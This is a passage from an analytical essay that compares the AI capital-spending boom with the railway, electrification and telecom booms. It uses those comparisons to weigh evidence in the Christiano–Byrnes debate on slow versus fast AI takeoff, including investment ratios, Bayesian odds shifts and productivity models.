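The American boom lasted much longer. Track mileage rose from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 (Wachter and Wachter 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). Spending averaged an estimated 2.4 percent of US GDP between 1865 and 1890 (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026, *Financing the AI Buildout*). Some sources put the peak year at around 5.4 percent, although data from the period are patchy (*AI vs. the railroads*, in the economics newsletter Noahpinion).

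Railway companies raised much of the money by selling bonds, with help from governments. A railway with full trains can still fail if it cannot pay its bondholders, and many did fail. Swedroe's *Risks to AI Capex from Overestimating Demand* attributes part of the financial panic of 1873 to overbuilding. The panic followed the collapse of Jay Cooke & Co., a bank tied to the Northern Pacific railroad. After another panic in 1893, courts took control of a large share of US track.

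The network kept growing through both panics and peaked at 254,000 miles in 1916. Cars and highways later took much of the traffic, and about 93,000 miles remained in 2020. Over the railroad era, from 1850 to 1910, output per person grew 2.8-fold, or 1.7 percent a year. That is far below the pace that Christiano's test requires, and railroads caused only part of the growth.

### Electrification

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on electrification averaged 1.1 percent of GDP from 1905 to 1925. Private utilities paid for most of it by selling bonds and shares. They could earn money early from lighting and streetcars, but factories took far longer to benefit. Wachter and Wachter, citing the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright, say that electrification took roughly 40 years to spread from the power sector to manufacturing and services.

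David's explanation concerns how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts that ran through the whole building. The first owners to buy electric motors often replaced the engine and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up cheaper single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and shut down one machine without stopping the others. Scrapping a working factory to get these benefits rarely made sense, so many owners waited until the old one wore out. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of factory power in 1899 and about half two decades later, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly in the 1920s.

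Many investors lost money anyway. Utility holding companies had borrowed heavily to buy one another. Several, including Samuel Insull's, collapsed in the early 1930s, but the power stations and lines stayed in use.

### Telecom and the unused fiber

Telecom investment in the late 1990s was smaller relative to the economy. It averaged 0.8 percent of GDP from 1996 to 2003 by Van Nieuwerburgh's count. Slok (2026), in *AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, puts the peak at 1.2 percent in 2000, and Wachter and Wachter put it at about 1.5 percent. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance fiber networks in the United States on the order of $100 billion.

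Telecom carriers built networks for demand that did not exist. Executives at WorldCom's internet business claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing almost thirteenfold a year. Researchers at AT&T's laboratories measured it at the time and found that it was roughly doubling each year.

*Financed Like Utilities* (Vedanjanam) estimates that roughly 3 percent of the fiber was in use after the bust. If so, traffic growing at the claimed rate would have filled the rest in about 17 months. At the measured rate it would have taken five years, and longer in practice, because better equipment at the ends of a cable let each strand carry more data. Few carriers could pay interest on an empty network for that long. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders, filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

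Losses spread beyond the carriers. The Globe and Mail's *The bursting of the AI bubble* calculates that a group of leading technology companies of 1999, including Cisco, Lucent, Nokia and Microsoft, lost their shareholders a combined 60 percent over the next ten years. Slok blames the telecom collapse for tipping the US economy into recession, though that recession was the mildest since the Second World War.

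The fiber stayed in the ground, and companies that bought it from bankrupt carriers did not have to recover the cost of laying it. When YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, much of the long-distance capacity they needed already existed. This surplus helped them grow quickly because they could add millions of users without waiting for another cable across the country. But they also needed fast connections into people's homes, which other companies were still building.

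### The booms on one measure

The table gives yearly investment in each boom as a share of GDP in the country where it took place. The British figures average Odlyzko's data over eight years, the same length as the AI projections. The capex row covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and uses Wachter and Wachter's figures from June 2026.

| Boom | Years | Average share of GDP | Highest year |
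|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1844–51 | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| American railroads | 1865–90 | 2.4% | about 5.4% |
| American electrification | 1905–25 | 1.1% | no figure |
| American telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.2–1.5% |
| AI, five companies' capex | 2025–26 | 1.8% | 2.4% (2026 forecast) |
| AI, Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 projection | 2025–32 | 2.8% | no figure |
| AI, his revised projection | 2025–32 | 3.6% | no figure |

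AI spending has already passed the electrification and telecom booms, but whether it will pass the American railroad boom depends on future spending. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports a revised projection of $10.3 trillion, including data centers, power systems and computing equipment.

In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh projected data center investment by pricing a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, or $41 million per megawatt, and multiplying that rate by the 200 gigawatts that developers might add in the United States from 2026 to 2032. The country had about 50 gigawatts when he wrote, so he assumed that developers would carry out plans to add four times the existing capacity. Every change of $10 million in the assumed cost per megawatt moves the total by $2 trillion. According to Noahpinion, this is the main reason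 his figures are higher than those of banks and rating agencies, which add up the dollars that companies have announced.

Even the historical figures have been revised. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) reports that the revised version puts railroads at an average of 2.2 percent over 1870 to 1890, and lowers the figure for the interstate highways from 1.6 to 1.1 percent for the same years. A gap of half a percentage point between two booms therefore means little.

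### Why published ratios differ

Estimates of AI investment range from under 1 percent of US GDP to over 6 percent, mostly because they count different things. At the low end, Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, puts AI-related investment inside the United States at about 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure, including non-AI infrastructure, came to about 1.5 percent. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, separates the two by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributing anything above it to AI.

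Adding software raises the figure a lot. The economics newsletter Apricitas gets about 3.5 percent by counting data centers, computers and software, though much of that software would exist without AI. Noahpinion reports that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis claims over 6 percent by also including chip-making equipment and energy.

Wachter and Wachter point out that their ratio divides the companies' worldwide capex by American output, so it overstates the American share. The four largest companies' plans for 2026 come to about 2.3 percent of US output but only 0.6 percent of world output. The problem is much smaller for British railways, since the money and the track were both mostly British.

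Most published ratios are gross, meaning they don't subtract depreciation on earlier investment. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year. If that rate applied to everything the five companies have bought since 2022, about $175 billion of their $755 billion in 2026 would replace lost value, and net investment would be 1.8 percent of GDP instead of 2.4. Buildings last longer than chips, so the actual difference between gross and net is smaller. Another adjustment subtracts imports, because foreign factories make much of the hardware, and buying it adds less to American output than the amount spent.

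Historical comparisons can also mix investment in one industry with investment across the whole economy. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* says that investment rose from 5 to 13 percent of British GDP between 1844 and 1847. Odlyzko's figures for all British investment, including factories and houses, rise from 6 to 15 percent over the same years, so The Economist's figures probably also cover all investment. Comparing them with AI spending alone would make the railway mania look almost twice as large as it was.

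### What the booms suggest about takeoff

In each of these booms, investment came before most of the gains, and the gains took years or decades to spread. Christiano expected the same order for AI. But none of these earlier technologies caused anything like a takeoff, so a large buildout before the payoff does not by itself distinguish AI from them.

Christiano's argument also requires investors to respond to what a technology earns, and the 1840s are a poor example of that. Between 1844 and 1847, railway investment rose almost ninefold while revenue rose by 68 percent, because people were paying for what they expected railways to earn. This supports one part of his argument, since it shows that investors will fund a technology long before it makes much money, and the early training runs in his argument depend on that. But investors who can be so wrong about demand may also miss a real opportunity,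 which weakens another part. People came to think that the 1830s boom, for example, had ended too soon.

The gap between AI revenue and investment is close to that of British railways in 1847, when revenue was 19 percent of the year's investment. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, $131 billion, is about 18 percent of what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026. The comparison is loose, since Google and Microsoft also earn money from AI and some of the spending has other uses. In Britain the gap closed within four years, mostly because investment fell by 77 percent. Revenue grew by 71 percent, which would not have closed the gap by itself.

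Builders also tend to keep little of the value they create. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. The $25 billion training run in the earlier example needed profits of $50 billion a year. A developer that kept only 3.7 percent of the value would need a system worth about $1.35 trillion a year to the world, more than 1 percent of world output. A company with a new and scarce product probably keeps a larger share at first. But a technology can be very useful and still give the next investor little evidence of profit.

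The fiber left unused after the telecom boom is better evidence for fast takeoff than for slow. When demand arrived, companies could meet it with existing capacity, so new services grew faster than they could have if the network had still needed to be built. A hardware overhang in AI would work similarly, with better algorithms getting more out of installed chips, just as better equipment at the ends of the cables got more out of installed fiber. A surplus can remove one bottleneck, but the services that used the fiber still took years to become large businesses.

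### Where the analogy breaks down

Railway investors could wait for demand, at least if they had not borrowed. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* notes that track laid in the 1880s was still economically viable in the 1920s, and that locomotives and carriages lasted 20 to 40 years. Fiber also lasts for decades. By contrast, Paul Kedrosky, an analyst quoted in Willison (2025), argues that AI data centers are short-lived and need frequent new hardware to stay profitable.

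British railways took 11 years to get back to their 1845 revenue per mile. Equipment that loses 25 percent of its value each year keeps only 4 percent after 11 years. At that rate, a company that spends $755 billion a year can maintain at most about $3 trillion worth of equipment. The same spending on track that loses 2.5 percent a year would maintain $30 trillion worth. AI companies therefore need revenue much sooner than railway companies did, and they need it again for every generation of chips.

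A chip loses value mainly because newer ones do the same work for less money, and it still works after its price has fallen. If performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year, as in Davidson's example, a developer could match $10 billion of five-year-old chips by spending about $1.4 billion on new ones. Old chips would help a late developer somewhat, but much less than their original price suggests. The building and its power supply, which last longer, account for roughly a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. He warns that even these may be costly to refit, because each generation of chips needs more power and cooling in the same space.

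The companies are also finding it harder to fund the buildout from their own cash flow. In 2020 the five largest spent 38 percent of their operating cash flow on capex. The Irish Times reports a forecast of 113 percent for 2026, which would require them to borrow or use savings. According to Quinn, the railway mania did less damage than it might have because banks mostly stayed out of it, although unemployment in Britain doubled. Private lenders are now financing many of the data centers, often on terms that outsiders cannot see.

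The largest difference is that the older technologies could not do research. Railways carried the iron for more railways, and electric motors ran in the factories that made generators, but people still had to design each improvement. AI systems already write most of the code at Anthropic, and in Davidson's model the work done by AI more than halves the time from partial to full automation. There is no historical example of a technology doing the research to improve itself, so we can't use past booms to estimate how quickly that would happen.

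Outside the AI companies, the old pattern seems to hold for now. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which just under 70 percent of firms used AI but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson offers an explanation similar to David's account of electric motors. He estimates that for every dollar firms spend on physical technology, they will spend another $9 or $10 on training, reorganization and other things that do not show up as output, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. If that ratio applied to the four companies' plans for 2026, firms would spend at least $6.5 trillion more, about a fifth of US output. Firms could not reorganize that much in a year, so either the ratio is too high for AI or most of the gains are many years away.

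AI companies can use their own systems for research in the meantime, so the 40-year delay after electrification is a better guide to how soon AI will change world output than to how soon AI will improve.

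## How strongly the spending counts as evidence for slow takeoff

Investors have funded large buildouts before, and no takeoff followed. How strongly the current buildout supports slow takeoff depends on how likely it would have been if a fast takeoff were coming. Christiano gave numerical estimates for this in a 2023 online comment, then debated them mostly with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms.

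### Christiano's calculation

Christiano asked how large the yearly impact of general AI systems would become before growth turned explosive. On the slow view, it would reach tens of trillions of dollars. On the fast view, growth would turn explosive earlier, and he guessed that the yearly impact by then would be between $10 million, roughly what ten people in a basement might manage, and $10 trillion, a little below the slow view's figure. He considered each of the six factors of ten in that range equally likely.

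Suppose AI reaches $1 billion a year and no jump has happened. The slow view predicted this with certainty. On the fast view, there was a one in three chance that the jump would already have come, because $1 billion is two of the six steps up the range. The fast view therefore gave the observation a probability of two thirds, and the odds move toward slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. For any yearly amount of R dollars, the rule is:

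**shift in the odds toward slow takeoff = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)**

Christiano guessed that 2023 revenue would be about $1 billion and thought it was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $10 billion during 2025, and their combined run rate is now about $131 billion.

He thought cost might be a sounder measure than revenue. Large technology companies may use much of AI's output themselves without recording any sales, and revenue also depends on accounting choices, such as whether a transaction takes place inside one firm or between two. The rough estimate of $575 billion for the four largest companies' AI capex in 2026 can serve as the cost figure.

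Christiano also said that a fast takeoff would remain technically possible until AI reached about $100 trillion a year, and he offered that figure as a more generous upper end. The range then has seven steps, and the rule becomes 7 / (14 − log₁₀ R).

| Yearly amount | What it stands for | Shift if the range ends at $10 trillion | Shift if it ends at $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Christiano's guess for 2023 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
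| $100 billion | His example of a later stage | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| $131 billion | Run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, late 2026 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| $575 billion | Four companies' AI capex, 2026 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| $1 trillion | Low forecast of the four companies' total capex, 2027 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

These shifts are moderate. Someone who gave fast takeoff a one in three chance, as Christiano did, and multiplied the odds of slow takeoff by 3.2 would drop to about 14 percent. Someone who started at 90 percent would drop to 74 percent. These changes are too large for anyone whose starting figure already took early AI revenue into account. Someone who had updated on the first $1 billion of revenue should multiply by 3.2 / 1.5, or about 2.1, and would go from one in three to 19 percent.

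Until the jump happens, the evidence can only count against fast takeoff. Christiano accepted this, and compared it to two people who expect the world to end, one on a particular date and the other thinking it could come at any moment before then. The second becomes less credible every day that nothing happens.

A commenter pointed out that the same reasoning also favors people who think AGI is impossible, since they didn't expect a jump either. The calculation compares two views of takeoff and leaves out the possibility that no takeoff happens.

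### Does a belief in fast takeoff predict anything about earlier AI?

Byrnes objected that Christiano could not turn his lack of a revenue forecast into an even spread from $10 million to $10 trillion and then count that spread against him. He did not regard large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, as early versions of AGI, which he expected to work differently. He therefore could not predict their revenue from his belief in a fast takeoff, just as a physicist cannot predict the half-life of tritium from the law of conservation of energy. To predict it, he would look at what the models could do and how large the markets were.

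Christiano replied that any claim about takeoff speed implies a limit on what earlier systems can do. If software that falls short of AGI transforms the world first, takeoff has been slow, whatever AGI does afterward. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect earlier software not to transform the world, and must place the limit on its impact somewhere. If someone is certain that the limit lies between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, their view loses no probability at $131 billion, but loses all of it as AI goes from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Christiano asked what principle would make an impact of $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

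He accepted one reason to expect a fast takeoff that doesn't involve a prediction about current systems. If AGI is only a few years away, other AI may not have time to become large. In that case, he said, the two sides mostly disagree about when AGI will arrive.

Byrnes then argued that it was never reasonable to predict that AI short of AGI would stall below $1 billion a year. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were using poor machine translation in the 1990s. On this argument, the range should start higher, which makes a large difference.

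| Where a fast takeoff might begin | Shift at $131 billion (revenue) | Shift at $575 billion (spending) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| $100 billion to $10 trillion | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 (none) | 1 (none) |

Byrnes's argument was strong at $1 billion but has weakened. Two companies now have more than twice the revenue he gave for the whole translation industry, and few people in 2023 would have called that obvious. He can still set his range higher, but he would need a reason other than the revenue growth itself.

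He also thought the revenue figure added little once people had seen what the models could do, and that anyone surprised by those abilities should change their mind because of them. The revenue was small beside an information technology industry worth over $1 trillion a year, and lower than he had expected. Christiano answered that it had not been obvious that a system trained to imitate human writing could handle customer support or help programmers. He saw revenue as a reasonable indicator of how general the automation was, and said that as it rose he would become more doubtful of claims of a fundamental divide.

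Another commenter defended Yudkowsky on the grounds that he distinguishes weak thinking, which may be worth a lot of money, from strong thinking, which can grow into general intelligence. Revenue from weak thinking can change his estimate of its market value without changing his belief that the two are distinct. If the evidence shifts the odds toward slow takeoff by a factor of about four, someone who was confident of a fast takeoff will still be fairly confident afterward.

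Christiano considered a factor of two to be real evidence, about as much as anyone usually gets when comparing serious views on a messy question. Ten such factors would lower a person's confidence from 99.9 percent to 50 percent, so nobody can keep ignoring one or two every few years. He wanted believers in fast takeoff to state their view in a form that evidence could change and to acknowledge the evidence so far, but he didn't demand that they abandon the view.

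In the same exchange he used revenue and investment as evidence about whether larger versions of current systems will soon transform the world. He thought rapid growth in both was almost certain if they will, and had perhaps a 25 percent chance if they won't. The growth is then about four times as likely if they will, and he reported raising his probability that they will from 25 to 50 percent. His 25 percent chance of growth without transformation treats such booms as fairly common, which the history of railways and fiber supports. This evidence bears on whether a takeoff comes from the current approach, and much less on how fast it would be.

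### What the companies' spending implies about productivity

The even spread treats a dollar of spending like a dollar of impact. In a June 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, of the investment firm Point72, instead asked how productive AI would have to be to justify the companies' spending.

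In the Wachter and Wachter model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar earns just enough to cover the equipment's loss of value and the return that investors require. The output of the AI sector is

**Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)**

where K is the stock of equipment and z is productivity. Under this formula, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in exact proportion to z. If companies want 2.7 times as much equipment as before, they must think that productivity has risen 2.7-fold. The required return cancels out, so the result does not depend on getting it right.

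The calculation starts from the $155 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent in 2022, which would maintain a $620 billion stock of equipment that loses 25 percent of its value a year. The five companies' actual and expected capex for 2024 to 2027 totals $2.45 trillion, enough to expand that stock to about $1.67 trillion, or 2.7 times its original size. The expansion would take $1.05 trillion of the total, replacing lost value in the first year would take $155 billion, and replacing it over the next three years would take $1.25 trillion.

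About 44 percent of the $2.45 trillion is the paper's own estimate for 2027, since no company had given a figure for that year. If spending in 2027 merely equaled the $755 billion the paper expected for 2026, the boom would shrink to 2.4-fold. With the higher plans that companies announced in October, it would be about 2.7-fold. If the equipment loses 15 percent of its value a year instead of 25 percent, it falls to 2.2-fold.

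The model's 2.7-fold boom applies only to the AI sector, which makes up 3.1 percent of output beforehand, so it raises total output by about 5 percent. Wachter and Wachter assume that another boom of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI sector's productivity compared with before | Extra growth by 2030 | AI's share of output |
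|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 5 points | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 20 points | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 58 points | 39% |

Only the moderate scenario follows from the spending. The other two come from the coin flips, which Jessica Wachter described in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026) as the best way to model the fact that nobody knows. The range of 5 to 58 points therefore mostly reflects uncertainty, and the capex figures do not make 58 points any more likely than 20.

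None of the scenarios meets Christiano's test by 2030. Even if all 58 points came within four years, on top of ordinary growth of 2.5 percent a year, output would rise by roughly 75 percent instead of doubling. The model covers the American economy, so the effect on world output would be smaller.

Five extra points is still far more than some economists expect. The paper contrasts it with Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, based on which tasks AI can do, that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. The two figures measure slightly different things, but if Acemoglu is close to right, the companies have bought far too much equipment.

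### What the model assumes about the companies

The model assumes the companies know what they are doing. An audience member on the June call suggested that Wachter and Wachter took this for granted from the start, and Jessica Wachter agreed. She conceded that companies might be investing without thinking about the future, which would be a problem for the argument. She trusted them because the largest American companies have mostly used their capital well over the past 20 years. The interviewer disagreed, pointing out that Meta had spent heavily on projects that failed.

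Wachter and Wachter give two reasons spending could exceed what productivity justifies. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as the builders of fiber networks were, or the companies may be in the kind of winner-take-all race that Golub described. To allow for the race, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Each company therefore needs a large gain to justify its own spending, but the calculation doesn't show that any of them will get one.

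Other assumptions lower the growth estimate. The model has no spillovers, so cheap AI does not make the rest of the economy more productive. Cautious managers may be spending too little, and a company that expects to become a monopoly would hold back capacity to keep prices high. Wachter and Wachter call their figures conservative compared with what some executives have forecast.

Jessica Wachter made a testable prediction that the companies' productivity should be 2.7 times higher by 2030 and their earnings should rise by roughly as much. According to the paper, the boom is visible in investment data but not yet in productivity data.

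### Spending on results or on expectations

Companies can buy equipment because AI already earns money, or because they think it soon will. The paper treats all the spending up to 2027 as a response to a productivity gain that has already happened. But its equations also allow companies to buy equipment for a gain that has not come. If a jump that multiplies productivity by m has a chance p of arriving in the next year, the equipment worth owning grows by this factor:

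**[(1 − p) + p × m^(2/3)]^(3/2)**

A 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold boom raises spending by 78 percent before anything has improved. Under the formula, several different beliefs would justify the purchases behind the whole 2.7-fold expansion.

| What the companies believe | Productivity gain so far | Chance of a jump each year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has already become much more productive | 2.7-fold | none | |
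| A large jump is about as likely as not | none | 50% | 4.9-fold |
| A huge jump is possible but unlikely | none | 10% | 33-fold |

In this model, companies could hold the last two beliefs for only a few years, because a permanent chance that large would make the companies infinitely valuable. But during those years, an outsider who saw only the capex could not tell which of the three beliefs they held. The first is close to the slow-takeoff view, in which revenue from weaker systems pays for stronger ones. Someone expecting a fast takeoff would believe something close to the third, and would have good reason to build data centers now.

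Some of the people directing the money expect sudden change. Wachter and Wachter cite Amodei's vision of millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, which he now expects around 2028. They calculate that these systems would add $52 trillion a year to output, about one boom more than their singularity scenario. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, forecast in May 2026 that the economy would double in five or six years. Such forecasts also help raise money, so they are imperfect evidence of what either man believes.

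In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, the investor dcahn concluded that nothing short of AGI could justify the data centers that companies were then proposing for the coming decade. Dcahn thought Microsoft and Amazon were mostly pursuing wider use of existing AI, while Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave were betting on AGI. Dcahn also thought the gap was growing between the probability of AGI that the spending implied and the probability that scientists would give. Spending was rising while several leading researchers were pushing their forecasts for AGI later.

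Dcahn wrote when ChatGPT's revenue run rate was about $12 billion and Anthropic's about $5 billion. The two companies' combined run rate has since grown almost eightfold, so existing revenue now explains more of the spending than it did then. The paper's assumptions give a rough idea of how much. Each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year, 25 to cover depreciation and 15 for investors. If we count only capex above the 2022 level, the four largest companies will own about $820 billion of AI equipment at the end of 2026, which has to earn around $330 billion a year.

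OpenAI and Anthropic's $131 billion would cover 40 percent of that if serving customers cost nothing beyond the equipment. The remaining 60 percent has to come from other AI revenue, including Google's and Microsoft's, or from growth that has not happened yet. Some of the equipment bought this year isn't running yet, so part of the shortfall is temporary. Still, a large share of the spending probably depends on expected growth.

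This makes revenue better evidence than capex that weaker systems are valuable, although Christiano prefers cost. Cost is the better measure when companies use AI themselves and never sell the output, but it overstates AI's impact when they are paying for a system that doesn't exist yet. On that reasoning, the shift of 3.2 from revenue is a safer reading of his calculation than the 4.8 from spending, though both depend on the range he chose for fast takeoff.

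Money spent in the hope of a sudden jump shrinks the spending overhang as much as money spent to serve paying customers, provided it goes to the right kind of AI. Dcahn doubted that it was, because most of it was going into larger language models, and high salaries were drawing researchers away from the university work where a different approach might begin.

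## How fast-takeoff proponents explain the buildout

Since 2023, people who still expect a fast takeoff have given three main explanations for why so much investment came before human-level AI, and these partly conflict. Some think the spending proves little because the real disagreement was about what happens once AI can do AI research. Byrnes thinks the money is going into the wrong kind of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the spending itself to cause the fast takeoff.

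### Waiting for AI to do AI research

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought (COT) before it answers. It does better on hard problems when it has more compute to reason with. *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a LessWrong post, concluded that takeoff would be smoother than people had feared. It argued that a developer could learn what a model trained with 100 times the compute could do by giving today's model 100 times the compute for each question. Most new abilities would then appear first in a slow and expensive form, as Christiano had expected.

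Commenters doubted that the method would work for every ability. One said that no amount of extra reasoning would let GPT-2, a model from 2019, solve problems from a difficult high-school mathematics competition. Another considered a developer who finds a design 100 times more efficient than the current one. If each tenfold increase in compute gives the same gain in ability, that developer gets two such gains at once, while rivals need 100 times as much compute to match them. A third thought that self-improvement would still take months rather than years, which they counted as a "sharp" takeoff. The post's writer called a transition of months or years "slow" and one of hours or days "fast", so the writer and this commenter could have expected the same events but described them in opposite terms.

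One participant on the fast-takeoff side argued that people had only expected sudden change once AI could do AI research and improve itself. They were mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far, but did not think most of the old debate had been about that period. They offered to bet, at odds of two to one, that the central predictions of Christiano's 2018 essay would fail, including the four-year doubling of world output. They were not very confident, though, and wanted clear terms first. They also expected the details to be hard to settle, because if the world ended there might be nobody left to collect. If they meant to stake two to win one, their odds were the reverse of Christiano's, who gave slow takeoff about a two in three chance.

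They offered the bet because AI was scaling much faster than it was producing economic value, and they expected automated research to widen the gap. Christiano counts heavy investment as a sign of slow takeoff. On this reading, the same investment has pushed AI's abilities ahead of its effect on the economy, which is what people living through a fast takeoff would see. Anyone who now expects human-level AI within two or three years has to expect it to arrive in an economy much like today's, which is a fast takeoff in Christiano's terms.

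Another participant could not imagine a magical threshold between automating 99.99 percent of their work and automating all of it, and guessed that AI was already doing about 20 percent. The person offering the bet agreed that it was a matter of degree. But progress can accelerate sharply without a threshold. At the lower end of Davidson's range for automated tasks, a steady rise in AI's share of research from 20 to 90 percent would take research from 1.25 to 10 times its old speed, with most of the gain coming at the end. Davidson's median simulation includes this effect and still takes about three years to go from partial to full automation. The argument explains why progress might look ordinary until late, but it does not by itself explain a takeoff of months.

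Yudkowsky has also moved his case away from the economic record. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first of its three parts, according to Astral Codex Ten's review, gives the basic case for why AI is dangerous. That case depends on what a superhuman system would do, and hardly at all on how much companies spent beforehand. MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate introduction from the same year, accepts that recent progress in machine learning seems to have brought general AI within reach. This view is closer to the mainstream than Yudkowsky's 2021 picture of a strange prototype.

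In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier wrote that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and did not fully explain some of its premises. The philosopher William MacAskill also criticized the book, but in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he denied believing that everything will be fine as long as AI keeps improving along its present trends. Some critics therefore accept the book's claim that a smooth record so far does not guarantee safety.

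This explanation keeps Yudkowsky's 2013 claim that ordinary trends stop being a guide once AI improves itself, but drops his view that trillions of dollars in AI spending before then were nearly ruled out. It also slightly misrepresents the 2021 debate, much of which was about the years before self-improvement.

If world output doubled over four years while people still did most of the research, that would refute the fast-takeoff explanation, and its defenders would lose the bet. The person who offered the bet said they would be mildly surprised if output doubled at all before growth became much faster. An earlier sign against the explanation would be laboratories handing most of their research to AI without progress speeding up much.

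### Money spent on the wrong kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends something close to the original fast-takeoff story, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years, and perhaps within a single training run. He thinks large language models will never be able to found a company on their own and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue, however much developers improve them. A person can do this, so some algorithm can, and he expects researchers to find it by working out how the brain learns.

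Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and he regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans split from chimpanzees. Humans later developed farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

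Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run such a system at human level and speed, and could also train it from scratch. Training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². A commenter on the essay put the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at roughly $200,000. At that rate, the training run would cost about $13,000. Once the method does anything that seems relevant to general intelligence, Byrnes expects that reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further work, which a team of 15 could do in two years.

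Christiano would ask why nobody has already found something so valuable. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits. He offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin, suitcases with wheels and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a $1 million prize, whose proof may turn out to be short and elegant. Decades of work and billions of dollars have produced dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. These examples show that a valuable discovery can come late, though suitcase wheels and the Riemann hypothesis attracted far less spending than AI.

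His better argument is that a half-working brain-like system would earn little, because it would have to compete with language models. A weaker version may well come first, as Christiano expects, but it will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do something language models can't. On this view, the buildout makes a surprise more likely, because it raises the standard that a new method has to meet before investors notice. The developers could also afford to keep experimenting, so they would not be looking for customers.

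Commenters on the essay mostly discussed whether the last stage would be so short. Ryan Greenblatt thought that developers would first get the new method working inefficiently on a large cluster and combine it with language models. He expected someone to automate large parts of AI research with a far bigger machine more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet those models took many years of research to reach their present level.

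Others argued that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of several separate innovations, each of which should make AI somewhat smarter. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of them would still do nothing that language models can't do, and that developing the rest might take only a few person-years. He also doubted that developers could speed things up by training the new system to imitate human text. He compared this to a device that made someone repeat whatever they had heard another person say in the same situation, which he thought would interfere with their understanding.

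Byrnes challenged critics to name something that would let the new system do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort. Greenblatt's answer was efficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain, and closing that gap would take a while. He estimated from DeepMind's Go programs that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much compute. Scaling up a $13,000 training run 300 times would cost about $4 million, which any AI company could pay immediately. If the first useful version already fills a large data center, nobody can buy 300 times as much compute at once, and reaching superintelligence takes years. So the disagreement depends largely on how much the first working version costs, and Byrnes bases his estimate on his own reading of neuroscience.

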